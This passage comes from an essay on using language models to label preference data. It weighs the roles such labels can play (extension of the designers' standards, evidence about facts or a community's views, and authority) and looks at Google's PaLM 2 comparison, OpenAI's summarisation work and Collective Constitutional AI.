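| Role | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Agreement with verified answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Agreement with a representative survey |
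| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | None based on accuracy alone |

A language model is best suited to cases where designers want their own standards applied to a million responses. The designers can write those standards down, label a few hundred pairs themselves and check whether the model or a hired labeller agrees with them more often. OpenAI's summarisation work suits this use, since Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and checked labellers against it. Google's test compared PaLM 2 with the hired labellers, not with the researchers whose standards those labellers were applying.

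A model can also supply evidence, but the quality of that evidence varies by subject. On factual questions, the value of its labels depends on its accuracy, which developers can check against known answers.

Evidence about a community's views must show the share of people who hold each view. Google did not check whether its soft labels match these shares, so a label of 0.6 may not mean that 60% of people would choose that response. Labeller agreement is the wrong measure here because disagreement between people is part of what needs to be measured.

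Authority seems to be the role a model is least able to fill. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a single annotator has no authority, but a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A model that predicted those decisions perfectly would still not have been chosen by anyone, just as an accurate opinion poll is not an election. Training on the public's writing does not seem to give a model authority either, because the people whose writing fills the web are not a representative sample and none of them took part in a decision.

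Human labels, as developers usually collect them, don't give the public a say in how models behave either. The workers who labelled TL;DR and HH were not a sample of the public, and OpenAI's workers had to apply the researchers' standards. Replacing their labels with PaLM 2's therefore took no such say away from the public.

People can also exercise authority before labelling begins. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group from outside the company, chosen to be representative, writes the principles, and a language model applies them to individual responses. The model's labels then follow the group's judgement instead of the developer's. The same approach could work for the psychiatrists' dispute. A group with the standing to decide could choose between the strict and lenient rules about a chatbot's limits, and a model could then apply the chosen rule far more consistently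 than a crowd of labellers would.
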